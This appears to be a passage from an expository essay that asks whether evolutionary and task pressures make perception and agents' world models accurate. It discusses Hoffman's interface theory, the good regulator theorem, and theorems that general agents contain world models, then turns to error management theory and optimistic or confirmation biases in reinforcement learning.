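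The conjecture is correct for an agent that must follow one rule of action whatever its current goal. In the four-state world, such an agent can average no more than 3/4 over the three tasks, even if it sees every state distinctly. It can reach that average by distinguishing only 00 from the other states. It needs a summary of payoffs averaged over its goals, which a coarse percept can supply. Berke and colleagues reply that animals don't act on such averages. Someone holding an apple needs to know whether it is good to eat when they are hungry and whether it is good to throw when a predator appears, and its average usefulness doesn't help with either. The pressure towards accuracy arises when perception stays the same across goals but action can change with them.

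Part of Hoffman's position still survives. In Dalla Riva's model, risk depends only on which states share a percept. The frog with swapped sensations for salt levels 3 and 9 would therefore still have zero risk, provided that the rest of its brain used them correctly. Dalla Riva calls such a representation fully veridical, but Hoffman would not, because he judges by structure. The theorem establishes that many goals preserve information about the world, but showing that they also preserve the world's order requires a further assumption about how the animal uses its percepts.

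### When the order of percepts matters

Regulating one's own body may provide such a use. Too little salt and too much salt are both harmful, so a percept tuned to payoff would feel the same for both. The animal would know that something was wrong but not whether to eat salt or drink water. The perception researcher Barton Anderson raised this objection to Hoffman's theory in 2015, and Dalla Riva treats it as an early statement of the argument from many tasks. Anderson argues that an animal that adjusts its behaviour within its lifetime needs percepts that rise and fall with the amount of the resource.

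This argument turns one of Hoffman's favourite kinds of evidence against him. Prakash and colleagues cite oxygen and blood glucose as resources with a best range, and these are the quantities for which an animal most needs to know whether it has too much or too little. The argument works even for a creature whose only goal is to stay healthy, because the value of eating salt and the value of drinking water depend on the same state in different ways. It is weaker where mistakes do little harm and their effects appear quickly, because an animal could then try a little salt, notice whether it felt worse, and adjust.

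Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* models a different use of order, based on bark beetles that judge a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. A beetle chooses among three trees. Its sense of smell sorts odour strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, into four ranked signals, and another part of its brain acts on them. When the single best odour strength is 0.5, Martínez recovers Hoffman's result. The best signals that follow payoffs earn an average of 0.67, compared with 0.48 for the best signals that preserve the order of odour strengths.

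Martínez then lets the ideal odour strength depend on the bark, with payoff peaking at 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones. Signals tuned to one kind of tree earn about 0.40, and signals tuned to both peaks at once earn 0.44. Order-preserving signals, which rank odours from weak to strong, earn 0.66 because the beetle can choose the weakest odour among dark trees and the strongest among light ones. They do better than payoff-tuned signals once the two peaks are more than about 0.15 apart. When the payoff curves mostly coincide, payoff-tuned signals do better, as they did in the simulations with two overlapping payoff functions.

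The comparison is slightly uneven because the beetle with ordered signals also uses its knowledge of the bark, whereas its rivals follow the same rule on every tree. Some of the gap between 0.66 and 0.44 therefore reflects flexible action rather than accurate smell. But flexibility is central to Martínez's explanation. The sense of smell can't determine what an odour is worth, because it lacks the information about bark. At best, it can pass on the odour's strength to a part of the brain that has both pieces of information and can work out the value. Order helps because the rule for combining them is so simple: go low on dark trees and high on light ones.

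### Environments that change

An animal's goals can also change over time even when its activity stays the same. Angelucci and colleagues imagine sparrows that eat worms. Because the sparrows prefer large worms, a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and the same number of worms then provides less food. A sparrow whose perception was tuned to the old payoffs would still treat the old number of worms as ideal, and its lineage might need generations to adjust. A sparrow that also perceived the size of worms could move to a place with more or bigger ones.

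In a mathematical model by Angelucci and colleagues, two resources rise and fall slightly out of step, and their joint value depends partly on the difference in timing. One species measures the exact value once, at the start, and keeps relying on that measurement. The other uses the same number of bits to keep rough track of both resources. The first species leads for a while, then falls behind as its measurement goes out of date. Angelucci and colleagues call the model a sketch, and it assumes that the first species cannot update its measure of value, which many animals can do by learning. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues list a 2026 article by J. Mattes among the studies of environmental change, and report that Mattes reused the published code and data of Berke and colleagues.

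Selection cannot favor an ability because it will be useful later. If the size of worms made no difference to sparrows for a very long time, mutations that removed their ability to see it would do them no harm, and the ability might disappear before it was needed. In a varied environment, animals keep the ability to make a distinction only if they need it often enough, or if they also need it for something else. Sparrows that must also judge the size of seeds and rivals will probably still be able to judge size when the worms begin to shrink.

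## What competence at many tasks forces an agent to know

Having many goals can keep a frog's perception accurate, but a world model must also predict the effects of actions, such as diverting a stream into a pool. Since 1970, researchers have published several theorems about whether an agent can do well without a world model.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the oldest of these results, now known as the good regulator theorem. A regulator is anything that responds to a system to control an outcome. With a thermostat, the weather is the system, the heating is the response, and together they determine the temperature of a room. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. It must also be simple, meaning that it never chooses at random between equally good responses.

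Suppose that in the same weather the thermostat sometimes chose a response that led to 19 degrees and sometimes one that led to 21. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two was already more common overall, so it wasn't the best thermostat. In any given weather, then, all the responses that a best regulator uses lead to the same outcome. If there are several, dropping all but one doesn't change the outcome, so the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and conclude that to be a successful and efficient regulator, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

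Having one response to each state is a very weak sense of "model", because it may be the same response every time. If a room had shutters that kept it at 20 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always closed them would be perfect, and its response would carry no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes this objection, and adds that a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would also count as good. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so a device that merely copied what it saw would count as a model of a very complicated system. Conant and Ashby allowed that some equally successful regulators are not models, but only those that randomise needlessly, so the regulator that always closes the shutters still counts as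 a model of the weather.

Wentworth also proved a version in which "model" has a stronger meaning. The regulator receives some information about the system, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it faces. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes every decision as well as possible and stores no more than it needs to. He also assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different posteriors about the system lead to different best answers for at least one decision. Under these assumptions, the stored information is equivalent to the regulator's posterior.

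The frog that chose between a clear pool yielding 15 young and a murky pool at level 2 or level 6 could safely forget whether it had given level 6 a probability of 0.1 or 0.7, because its choice was the same either way. It would have to remember the difference between 0.60 and 0.61 only if it might meet a clear pool yielding between 12.8 and 12.98 young. Only a frog that might meet clear pools of every possible yield, and that always chose correctly, would have to remember its exact posterior. Real agents make mistakes, and the more recent theorems allow for them by limiting an agent's regret instead of requiring perfection.

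### Changed environments and new goals

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered agents that keep doing well when their environment changes. Suppose reeds mostly grow beside fresh pools, so a frog can use reeds as a sign of fresh water. The frog can't tell from this pattern whether fresh water helps reeds grow or reeds make the water fresher. If someone cuts the reeds down, the water will become saltier only if the reeds were keeping it fresh. A frog that had to choose well after any such change would need to know which explanation is right.

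Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a rich enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what affects what. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem assumes the agent knows which change has occurred. A frog that didn't already know someone had cut the reeds would have the further problem of finding out.

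*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The agent then needs to know less. It can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combination of reeds and salinity, even if it doesn't know whether the reeds affect the salinity or the other way round.

### How a choice reveals a probability

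In Richens and colleagues' setting, the environment has a finite number of states and its rules never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. If it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The agent accepts goals as instructions, and some goals offer a choice. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The repair consists of many steps, any of which might fail, and the engineer may be hard to find. If the robot usually chooses well, its choice is evidence of which option is more likely to succeed.

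Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The depth n is the largest number of successive subgoals it can handle. The failure rate δ limits its regret by requiring that, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

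Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 at each try. Observers who don't know this number can recover it from the robot's choices:

1. They give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can first move left, and then open the door *at most* k times in ten tries. Or it can first move right, and then open the door *more than* k times in ten tries.
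2. The robot can't influence the door, so its first move amounts to a bet on the number of successes.
3. The observers repeat the instruction with higher and higher values of k, and note when the robot switches from right to left.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
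| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect robot switches to moving left at k = 3, as it would for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. An imperfect robot can make the wrong move only when the two chances are fairly close. With a failure rate of 0.4, it needs at least 60% of the best possible chance. It could therefore move left at k = 2, where moving left gives it a chance of 0.38, which is 62% of the 0.62 it would get by moving right. It would still have to move left at k = 3, where moving right would give it only 54% of the best possible chance.

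In general, the switching point has to lie near the middle of the distribution of successes. If the robot switches at k*, both "k* or fewer" and "k* or more" must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.47 for δ = 0.1. The number of successes is rarely far from its average, so k* divided by the number of tries is close to P. Each try adds two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first move adds another, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. From this, Richens and colleagues derive a limit on the error of the estimate P̂:

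|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105 if P is 0.5. If P is 0.01, the limit is about 0.021, more than twice the probability. The agent may then choose as if the event never happened. Even a perfect agent could do this. An event with a probability of 0.01 has a 78% chance of never occurring in 25 tries, so the best bet is always on the smaller number of successes. The same is true of every probability below about 0.027. For an event with a probability of 0.01 to change the agent's choice, the goal would have to include at least 69 tries, which gives it a depth of 139. An agent can therefore do very well at fairly long goals without learning about rare events, some of which may be disasters.

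Longer goals can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 451 has the same error limit as one with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51. Halving the error limit requires four times the depth. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require goals with more than 5,500 successive subgoals.

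Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a complete policy doesn't reveal what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues start with both a policy and the goals it serves, which together determine the environment in their setting. Their proof uses only a small family of bets about each transition, so the agent doesn't need to be competent at every conceivable goal.

### The experiment and the exemption for immediate goals

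Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length. They then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler set of bets than in the proof. With goal depths of up to 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the shortest records and 0.034 for those with the longest. The theorem gave no guarantee for any of these agents, because every one failed completely at some goals. The estimates still improved as the agents became better at long goals.

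The agents planned with explicit models that they had learned from the records. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. If the reported averages cover all 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, the method's estimates were only modestly more accurate than guessing zero every time, even for the best agents. Most of those combinations have a probability of zero, and guessing zero for all of them would give a mean error of 0.05.

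Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the very next state. A robot that wants a door open after one action only needs to know which action is most likely to open it. It should push if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 60%, but also if the figures are 9% and 6%. Its choice shows that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but doesn't put a limit on either probability. If every action has the same effects, any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. A frog that only ever chose among the pools within reach would similarly need to rank them, but not to predict how its actions might change them.

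The theorems differ because the goals are structured differently, not just because long tasks are hard. In the either-or goals, the agent has to compare two possible results of the *same* series of actions, so ranking actions is not enough. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks of this kind could explain how animals came to have world models, without special causes such as social life. An animal that might die at its first mistake would have to choose well the first time. This explanation is possible, but the theorem establishes only what success at such tasks requires, not whether ancestral animals often faced bets about many repetitions of one uncertain event.

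### Average regret and single bets

A guarantee that covers every goal is a lot to ask of a real agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average, and allows the agent to choose at random. The argument starts from a single bet for or against some event. Let p be the probability of the likelier result and w the probability that the agent bets on the other one. The agent wins with probability (1 − w)p + w(1 − p), but could have won with probability p, so its regret as a share of the best possible result is

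δ = w · (2p − 1)/p.

Nayebi writes this as δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m), where m = p − ½ is the margin. Low regret therefore limits the number of wrong bets, but the limit depends on how lopsided the bet is.

| Probability of the likelier result | Regret of an agent that always bets wrongly | Most wrong bets possible at a regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 15% |
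| 0.95 | 0.95 | 11% |

Being wrong every time about events that are almost coin flips hardly affects an agent's chance of being selected, but a selected agent can't often be wrong about events with clear odds. To rule out constant policies like the closed shutters, Nayebi also requires a mix of tests, some with likely events and some with unlikely ones.

Nayebi adds up many such bets to show that low average regret is enough to recover an approximate world model. This result covers agents that fail completely at a few goals, as those in the experiment did. Its guarantee is weaker than Richens and colleagues' in one respect. Their limit on the model's error shrinks to zero as goals get longer, whatever the failure rate, but Nayebi's includes a term that is larger than the average regret and that longer goals don't remove. An agent could know nothing about a small part of its environment and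 still have low average regret.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires the agent to do well at every goal but allows random policies. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin before every either-or goal, and carried out its choice perfectly, would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. With 25 tries, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, Cifuentes's error limit is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that never randomises.

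Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Each goal now allows only two sequences, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row, whereas the original "at most k successes in ten tries" allows a great many. An agent that never randomises and has a failure rate below one half then reveals P with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The error shrinks faster than in the original theorem, even though the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

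### When the agent cannot see everything

Most agents see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes proves that the same error limit holds for them, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. After the first move, it can wander at random until it has made enough tries, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only has to know which result is more likely. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could perform perfectly and know nothing about the true states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

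Nayebi avoids the problem by having the agent bet on future observations, predicting whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Simple bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, so an agent that was always right might make the same bets in environments where the probability was 0.6 and 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.73, and ten lotteries offer chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers the event to the first seven lotteries and the other three lotteries to the event, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The clear pools of different yields revealed the frog's posterior in the same way. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error)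 is at most 0.15.

An agent that can't see everything also needs memory. Suppose a pool looks the same whether or not it has rained upstream, but has a 75% chance of being fresh after rain and a 25% chance otherwise. A frog whose memory is the same in both cases must make the same bet, or randomise in the same way, so its average regret is at least one third. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two histories. If the best answers also vary with some lasting condition, such as the season, the memory has to track that condition when it matters. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions because they can influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't suggest that the agent feels anything.

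Yamin and colleagues study the same need in agents that must work out which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that state. The memories need to differ only if no single action is good enough in both environments.

To test this, Yamin and colleagues built a small world called ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach. In one version the up and down controls work normally, and in the other they are reversed, but the agent doesn't know which version it is in. An agent without memory can succeed half the time by always committing to one arm, but the one they trained succeeded only 19% of the time because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with some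 form of memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that received the version as part of its input always succeeded. An agent with both memory and this extra input succeeded only 78% of the time, so part of the memory agents' shortfall came from the difficulty of training them, not from missing information.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the version from the agents' internal states. When the agents first reached the fork, they had no evidence about the controls, and the classifier did no better than chance. After the agents entered an arm and returned, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for those with memory, but only half the time for the one without.

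Telling two environments apart requires much less information than modelling them. In ForkWorld, a single stored bit is enough. Yamin and colleagues therefore prove a further theorem, which assumes that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a range of test goals. One can then recover the approximate effects of actions from the memory. The assumption contains much of the conclusion, because the value of each test goal is an average over possible next states. At the fork in ForkWorld, a decoder mispredicted 17% of next states when it used the memory of one recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Always guessing the most common next state was wrong 46% of the time. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

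### What the agent may lack even so

These theorems concern information, and an agent can hold information without using it as a model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations of it. Richens and colleagues reply that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent. But suppose an agent in their 20-state environment worked entirely from a list of correct first moves, with directions for getting from each state to every other. For goals with 25 tries, the list would need about 52,000 first moves for each starting point. An observer could calculate the environment's probabilities from the list, even though the agent never did. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not establish whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

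The theorem therefore doesn't exclude odd beliefs. If Paul has exchanged life and death in both his beliefs and his desires, he makes the same choices as anyone else, and observers could recover the same accurate model from his choices. Finding out what an agent *believes* requires a different assumption, that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. Richens and colleagues show that their method then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that believed the stiff door opened 60% of the time would switch at k = 6 instead of k = 3. Observers could infer this belief from its consistent choices, and could tell that it was false from the robot's poor results at k = 3, 4 and 5.

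The method can also miss knowledge. An agent may have an accurate model but plan so badly that its choices don't reflect the model. Researchers who can examine the agent's internal activity might find it anyway.

Nayebi proves that knowing the probability of each outcome of every action does not, in general, settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that two buttons each open a door half the time, and the agent can press only one at any moment. In one world, a hidden coin toss at each moment determines whether both buttons work or neither does. In another, the toss determines which one works. Each button has the same probability of success in both worlds, but when the left button has just failed, the right one would have failed too in the first world and worked in the second. Success at the betting goals therefore doesn't force an agent to have the right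 answers to such counterfactual questions.

An agent does not need to make distinctions in memory or prediction that none of its tasks depend on, just as it does not need to make them in perception. These theorems allow it to hold false beliefs about matters that do not affect whether it achieves its goals.

### Whether capable agents come to resemble one another

If a task requires a distinction, every agent that does well at it must make that distinction. This suggests capable agents should have similar internal representations. Huh and colleagues made an empirical claim of this kind in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that learning drives AI systems towards a shared statistical model of reality. Nayebi cites studies that found similarities between artificial systems and the parts of animal brains involved in vision, hearing, movement, memory and language. A 2025 study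 extended the comparison to autonomous agents and the whole brains of larval zebrafish.

Nayebi also proves a version of convergence under strict conditions. Both agents must have nearly zero regret on the same tests, and neither may store any distinction that the tests don't require. Their memories then contain exactly the same distinctions, though possibly under different labels. Take the world with states 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the tests require only the left digit, each agent's memory must merge 00 with 01, and 10 with 11. An agent whose tests required only the right digit would merge 00 with 10, and 01 with 11, while an agent with spare memory might keep all four states separate. Training doesn't generally ensure that a network stores no more than it needs, so real networks could perform equally well and still store different distinctions.

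Agreement up to a change of labels is also weaker than the resemblance the hypothesis suggests. A frog whose sensations for salt levels 3 and 9 are swapped makes the same distinctions as a normal frog, but its sensations are in a different order. If two networks arranged many things in the same order or at similar distances, Nayebi's theorem alone would not explain it. Something else about the networks would have to favour that arrangement, perhaps a simple rule for using it, like the beetles' rule of looking for weak odours on dark trees and strong ones on light trees.

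Agreement between agents also doesn't establish that they are right. The two agents that know only the left digit agree, but both lack the same information. Two networks trained to predict the same texts could agree on an error that the texts repeat. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when the agents learned from different material, such as one from pictures and the other from text, but even then the same people may have chosen what to photograph and what to write about.

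## Unequal costs of error

A useful fiction is a false belief that increases an agent's success, unlike false beliefs that make no difference to it. Some psychologists look for useful fictions in situations where one kind of mistake does far more harm than another.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it runs away, it loses 1 unit of fitness. If it stays, it loses nothing when the grass is empty and 100 units when a predator is there. If the chance of a predator is p, staying has an expected loss of 100p, so the animal should run whenever p is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, then over a hundred rustles an animal that always runs loses 100 units, and one that never runs loses about 200. The animal that always runs does better, even though it makes about 98 mistakes and the other makes about two.

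The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. A detector that goes off whenever someone burns toast is a nuisance, but one that stays silent during a fire can be fatal. Neurotorium's *The smoke detector principle* says that mistaking some harmless things for threats is safer than ignoring a real one.

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, apply similar reasoning to judgments about other people. They argue that selection produced predictable biases where one error did more harm than the other over evolutionary history. They use this theory to explain why men overestimate women's sexual interest, and to predict that women underestimate men's commitment. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extend it to many other biases, including errors in judging when an approaching object will arrive. Johnson et al. (2013) also regard biases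 in decision-making as solutions to problems that our ancestors faced.

### Cautious action on an accurate belief

The animal in the grass can be right to run from a 2% risk while correctly believing that the risk is only 2%. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) makes this its central objection to the theory. It distinguishes a bias in behaviour, making one kind of error more often than another, from a bias in belief, departing systematically from the probabilities that the evidence supports. In its example, a film star will approach any woman who has more than a 1% chance of welcoming it. He knows that 2% of women would, so he approaches everyone and is rejected 98% of the time, which makes him look deluded even though his beliefs are accurate.

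In this model, the best threshold for action is a probability of 1/(1 + z), where z is how many times worse the more harmful error is. Staying when there is a predator loses the animal 99 units more than running, and running from nothing wastes 1, so z is 99 and the animal does best to run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1%. The threshold falls fastest while z is small: it is 50% when both errors are equally bad and 10% when one is nine times worse. Even a moderate inequality can therefore produce very cautious behaviour without any false belief.

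Adding a false belief would make things worse, because the animal would in effect double-count the harm of being caught. If it already ran at a 1% chance of a predator and also thought predators were ten times as likely as they were, it would run when the true chance was 0.1%, and give up 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

A low threshold doesn't make accuracy less useful either. Suppose the grass rustles 99% of the time when a predator is near and 20% of the time otherwise. Where a predator is near one time in a thousand, a rustle raises the chance that one is near to about 0.5%, and the animal should stay. Where a predator is near one time in two hundred, a rustle raises the chance to about 2.4%, and the animal should run. An animal that can't tell the two places apart will respond wrongly to a rustle in one of them.

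Part of the confusion comes from Haselton and Nettle's definition of "adopting a belief", which, as McKay and Efferson point out, is "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, an animal that runs at a 2% chance of a predator believes there is one. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are not. The running animal does as well as it can, so it has no outcome bias, but it may or may not have a cognitive bias.

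As with Paul and the tiger, behaviour alone can't settle that question. McKay and Efferson show that an animal might run more often because it thinks predators are more common, because it thinks being caught is worse, or because it more often thinks it is in a place where one error is worse than the other.

In an experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, people foraged on a computer and predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They guessed as if successes came in streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Both kinds of wrong guess carried the same penalty, so unequal costs could not explain the pattern. But every way of guessing coin tosses earns the same on average, so people who knew the sequence was random could have made the same guesses. A better test would use a task in which biased and accurate beliefs lead to different choices.

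### When the bias moves into the belief

Now suppose the animal runs only if it thinks a predator is more likely than not, and no available mutation changes this rule. It can still run at the right times if it registers a true chance of 1% as 50%. To do this consistently, it must multiply the odds of a predator by 99, which turns a true chance of 2% into 67%. Its estimates are badly wrong, but it runs exactly when an accurate animal with the right threshold would. It also does better than an accurate animal with the same fixed rule, so its exaggerated estimate of danger is a useful fiction.

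Cognitive limits can have a similar effect. McKay and Efferson discuss a listener who must prepare for an approaching object. Haselton and Nettle argue that expecting the object too early is better than expecting it too late. McKay and Efferson reply that estimating the time correctly and preparing early is better still, and that an early error becomes the better option only if something prevents the brain from estimating accurately. They suggest that the circuits for exact inference might take too many resources, but leave that question to others.

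A bias may also shift from individual actions to a belief that drives many of them. A single alarm signal might make an animal run, stop feeding and call to its young. If false alarms do little harm in all three cases, exaggerating the signal could replace adjusting each action separately.

Exaggerating the danger causes trouble when the possible losses differ between acts. Suppose the animal has a nest, and would lose 60 units by abandoning its eggs or 100 by staying and being caught. It should leave only if the chance of a predator is above 60%. An animal that multiplies the odds by 99 will register 60% when the true chance is about 1.5%, and give up eggs worth 60 units to avoid an expected loss of 1.5. It would do better with an accurate signal and a different threshold for each act, for much the same reason that a frog with several goals needs to perceive salinity. In *When Is It Selectively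 Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* (2001), the philosopher Christopher Stephens examined "better safe than sorry" arguments and concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, though not in all.

A false belief can help an agent by offsetting another fault that the agent can't change, but it stops helping once that fault is repaired. If a mutation gave the fearful animal the right threshold of 1% but left its beliefs unchanged, it would run when the true chance of a predator was only about one in 9,800. Correcting only its beliefs would make it stay until a predator was more likely than not. Selection can therefore preserve both faults, because repairing either one alone makes the animal less successful.

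People may have offsetting faults of this kind. *Why so gloomy?* reports an experiment with a "bandit" task, in which people choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of reward. At the end of a game, participants underestimated how often the options they hadn't chosen would have produced a reward. *Features or Bugs*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, suggests that this pessimism helps because people also tend to assume that reward rates are changing when they are not, and choose by an overly simple rule. Low expectations of the alternatives discourage them from leaving a good option, so they choose nearly as well as possible despite these faults.

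### Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

Bandit tasks also make it possible to calculate when a false belief pays. After each try, a simple learning agent adjusts its estimate V of an option's value by

V ← V + α · (R − V),

where R is the reward it received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If the option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and α is small, V settles close to p.

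Now give the agent a rate α⁺ for outcomes better than it expected and another rate α⁻ for worse ones. Its estimate settles where the average step up, p · α⁺ · (1 − V), equals the average step down, (1 − p) · α⁻ · V. With b = α⁺/α⁻, this gives

V = bp / (bp + 1 − p).

The agent has multiplied the true odds of a reward by b, just as the fearful animal multiplied the odds of a predator.

*Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (Cazé and van der Meer, 2010) compared a learner that learns equally from good and bad outcomes with a "gain learner", which learns more from good ones, and a "loss learner", which learns more from bad ones. The gain learner did best when choosing between two options that gave a reward 10% and 20% of the time, and the loss learner did best when the rates were 80% and 90%.

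The formula explains why. Suppose the agent's choices are noisy, so that it picks the better option with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−(V₁ − V₂)/β]),

where V₁ is its estimate for the better option, V₂ its estimate for the worse one, and β the amount of noise. The table assumes that β is 0.1, that b is 4 for the gain learner and ¼ for the loss learner, and that the estimates have settled.

| Learner | Estimates when the true chances are 0.1 and 0.2 | Picks the better option | Estimates when the true chances are 0.8 and 0.9 | Picks the better option |
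|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.10 and 0.20 | 73% | 0.80 and 0.90 | 73% |
| Gain | 0.31 and 0.50 | 87% | 0.94 and 0.97 | 58% |
| Loss | 0.03 and 0.06 | 58% | 0.50 and 0.69 | 87% |

When rewards are rare, the gain learner overestimates both options but almost doubles the gap between them, so noise is less likely to reverse its choice. When rewards are common, the same bias pushes both estimates close to 1 and shrinks the gap. Because the choice depends only on the gap divided by β, distorting the estimates to widen the gap has the same effect as reducing the noise. An even learner with about half as much noise would therefore choose as well as the best learner in each case.

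### Learning that favours the agent's own choices

An agent that doesn't know whether rewards will be rare or common can't tell which of these biases it needs. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, studied a bias that works in both cases if the agent sees the reward each option would have given. The agent uses a higher learning rate, α_C, when the option it chose does better than expected or the one it rejected does worse. It uses a lower rate, α_D, when the chosen option does worse than expected or the rejected one does better.

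Simulated agents chose between two options 1,024 times, with 45 pairs of reward probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The simulations compared the best confirming agent with one that averaged all the outcomes it had seen, which is the best method when the probabilities stay fixed and choices are free of noise.

| Noise (β) | Best ratio of α_C to α_D | Confirming agent's reward, relative to averaging |
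|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | About 0.2% lower |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.6% higher |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4.6% higher |
| 0.3 | 7 | 5.5% higher |

The advantage disappeared again when noise made choices almost random. With noisy choices, moderate bias also helped when the reward probabilities drifted or suddenly reversed. But if the agent saw only the result of the option it chose, favouring good outcomes helped when rewards were rare and did harm when they were common, as in the earlier simulations.

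Too much bias can trap an agent in a false belief about which option is better. Suppose one option pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, and an agent with a ratio of 3 always picks the one it values more. If it starts out preferring the better option, its estimates settle at about 0.82 for that option and 0.18 for the other. If early luck favours the worse option, they can settle at 0.67 for the worse option and 0.33 for the better one, because the agent discounts the evidence against its choice. Lefebvre and colleagues derive that, for an agent without noise, this trap appears when the ratio exceeds the square root of the better option's odds of paying divided by the worse option's odds. This threshold is only 1.5 for 60% and 40%, but 9 for 90% and 10%.

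Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that people have a ratio of about 3. A bias this strong would help in many of the noisy simulations but do harm where people choose carefully and conditions change. They suggest that our ancestors often had to decide quickly, and therefore noisily, whereas people today can often take their time. Their comparison gives every agent the same amount of noise, and they accept that an unbiased agent with less noise could do as well as a biased one with more.

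The evidence that real learners have this bias is considerable but indirect. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* finds unequal learning rates in several species and argues that they produce overoptimistic expectations. When Lefebvre and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with human participants, most people's estimated rates were close to the best ones for their level of noise. But researchers infer these rates from choices, and a habit of repeating earlier choices might alone produce similar behaviour. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that such a habit might also protect against noise. The bias would then again lie in people's actions, and their estimates could be accurate.

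Newer simulations confirm that the best bias depends on the environment. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024), agents tended to earn more if they learned little from bad outcomes in a stable environment and a lot from them in a changeable one, where a run of bad outcomes is often the first sign of a change. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) extends the case for a limited bias from single agents to groups.

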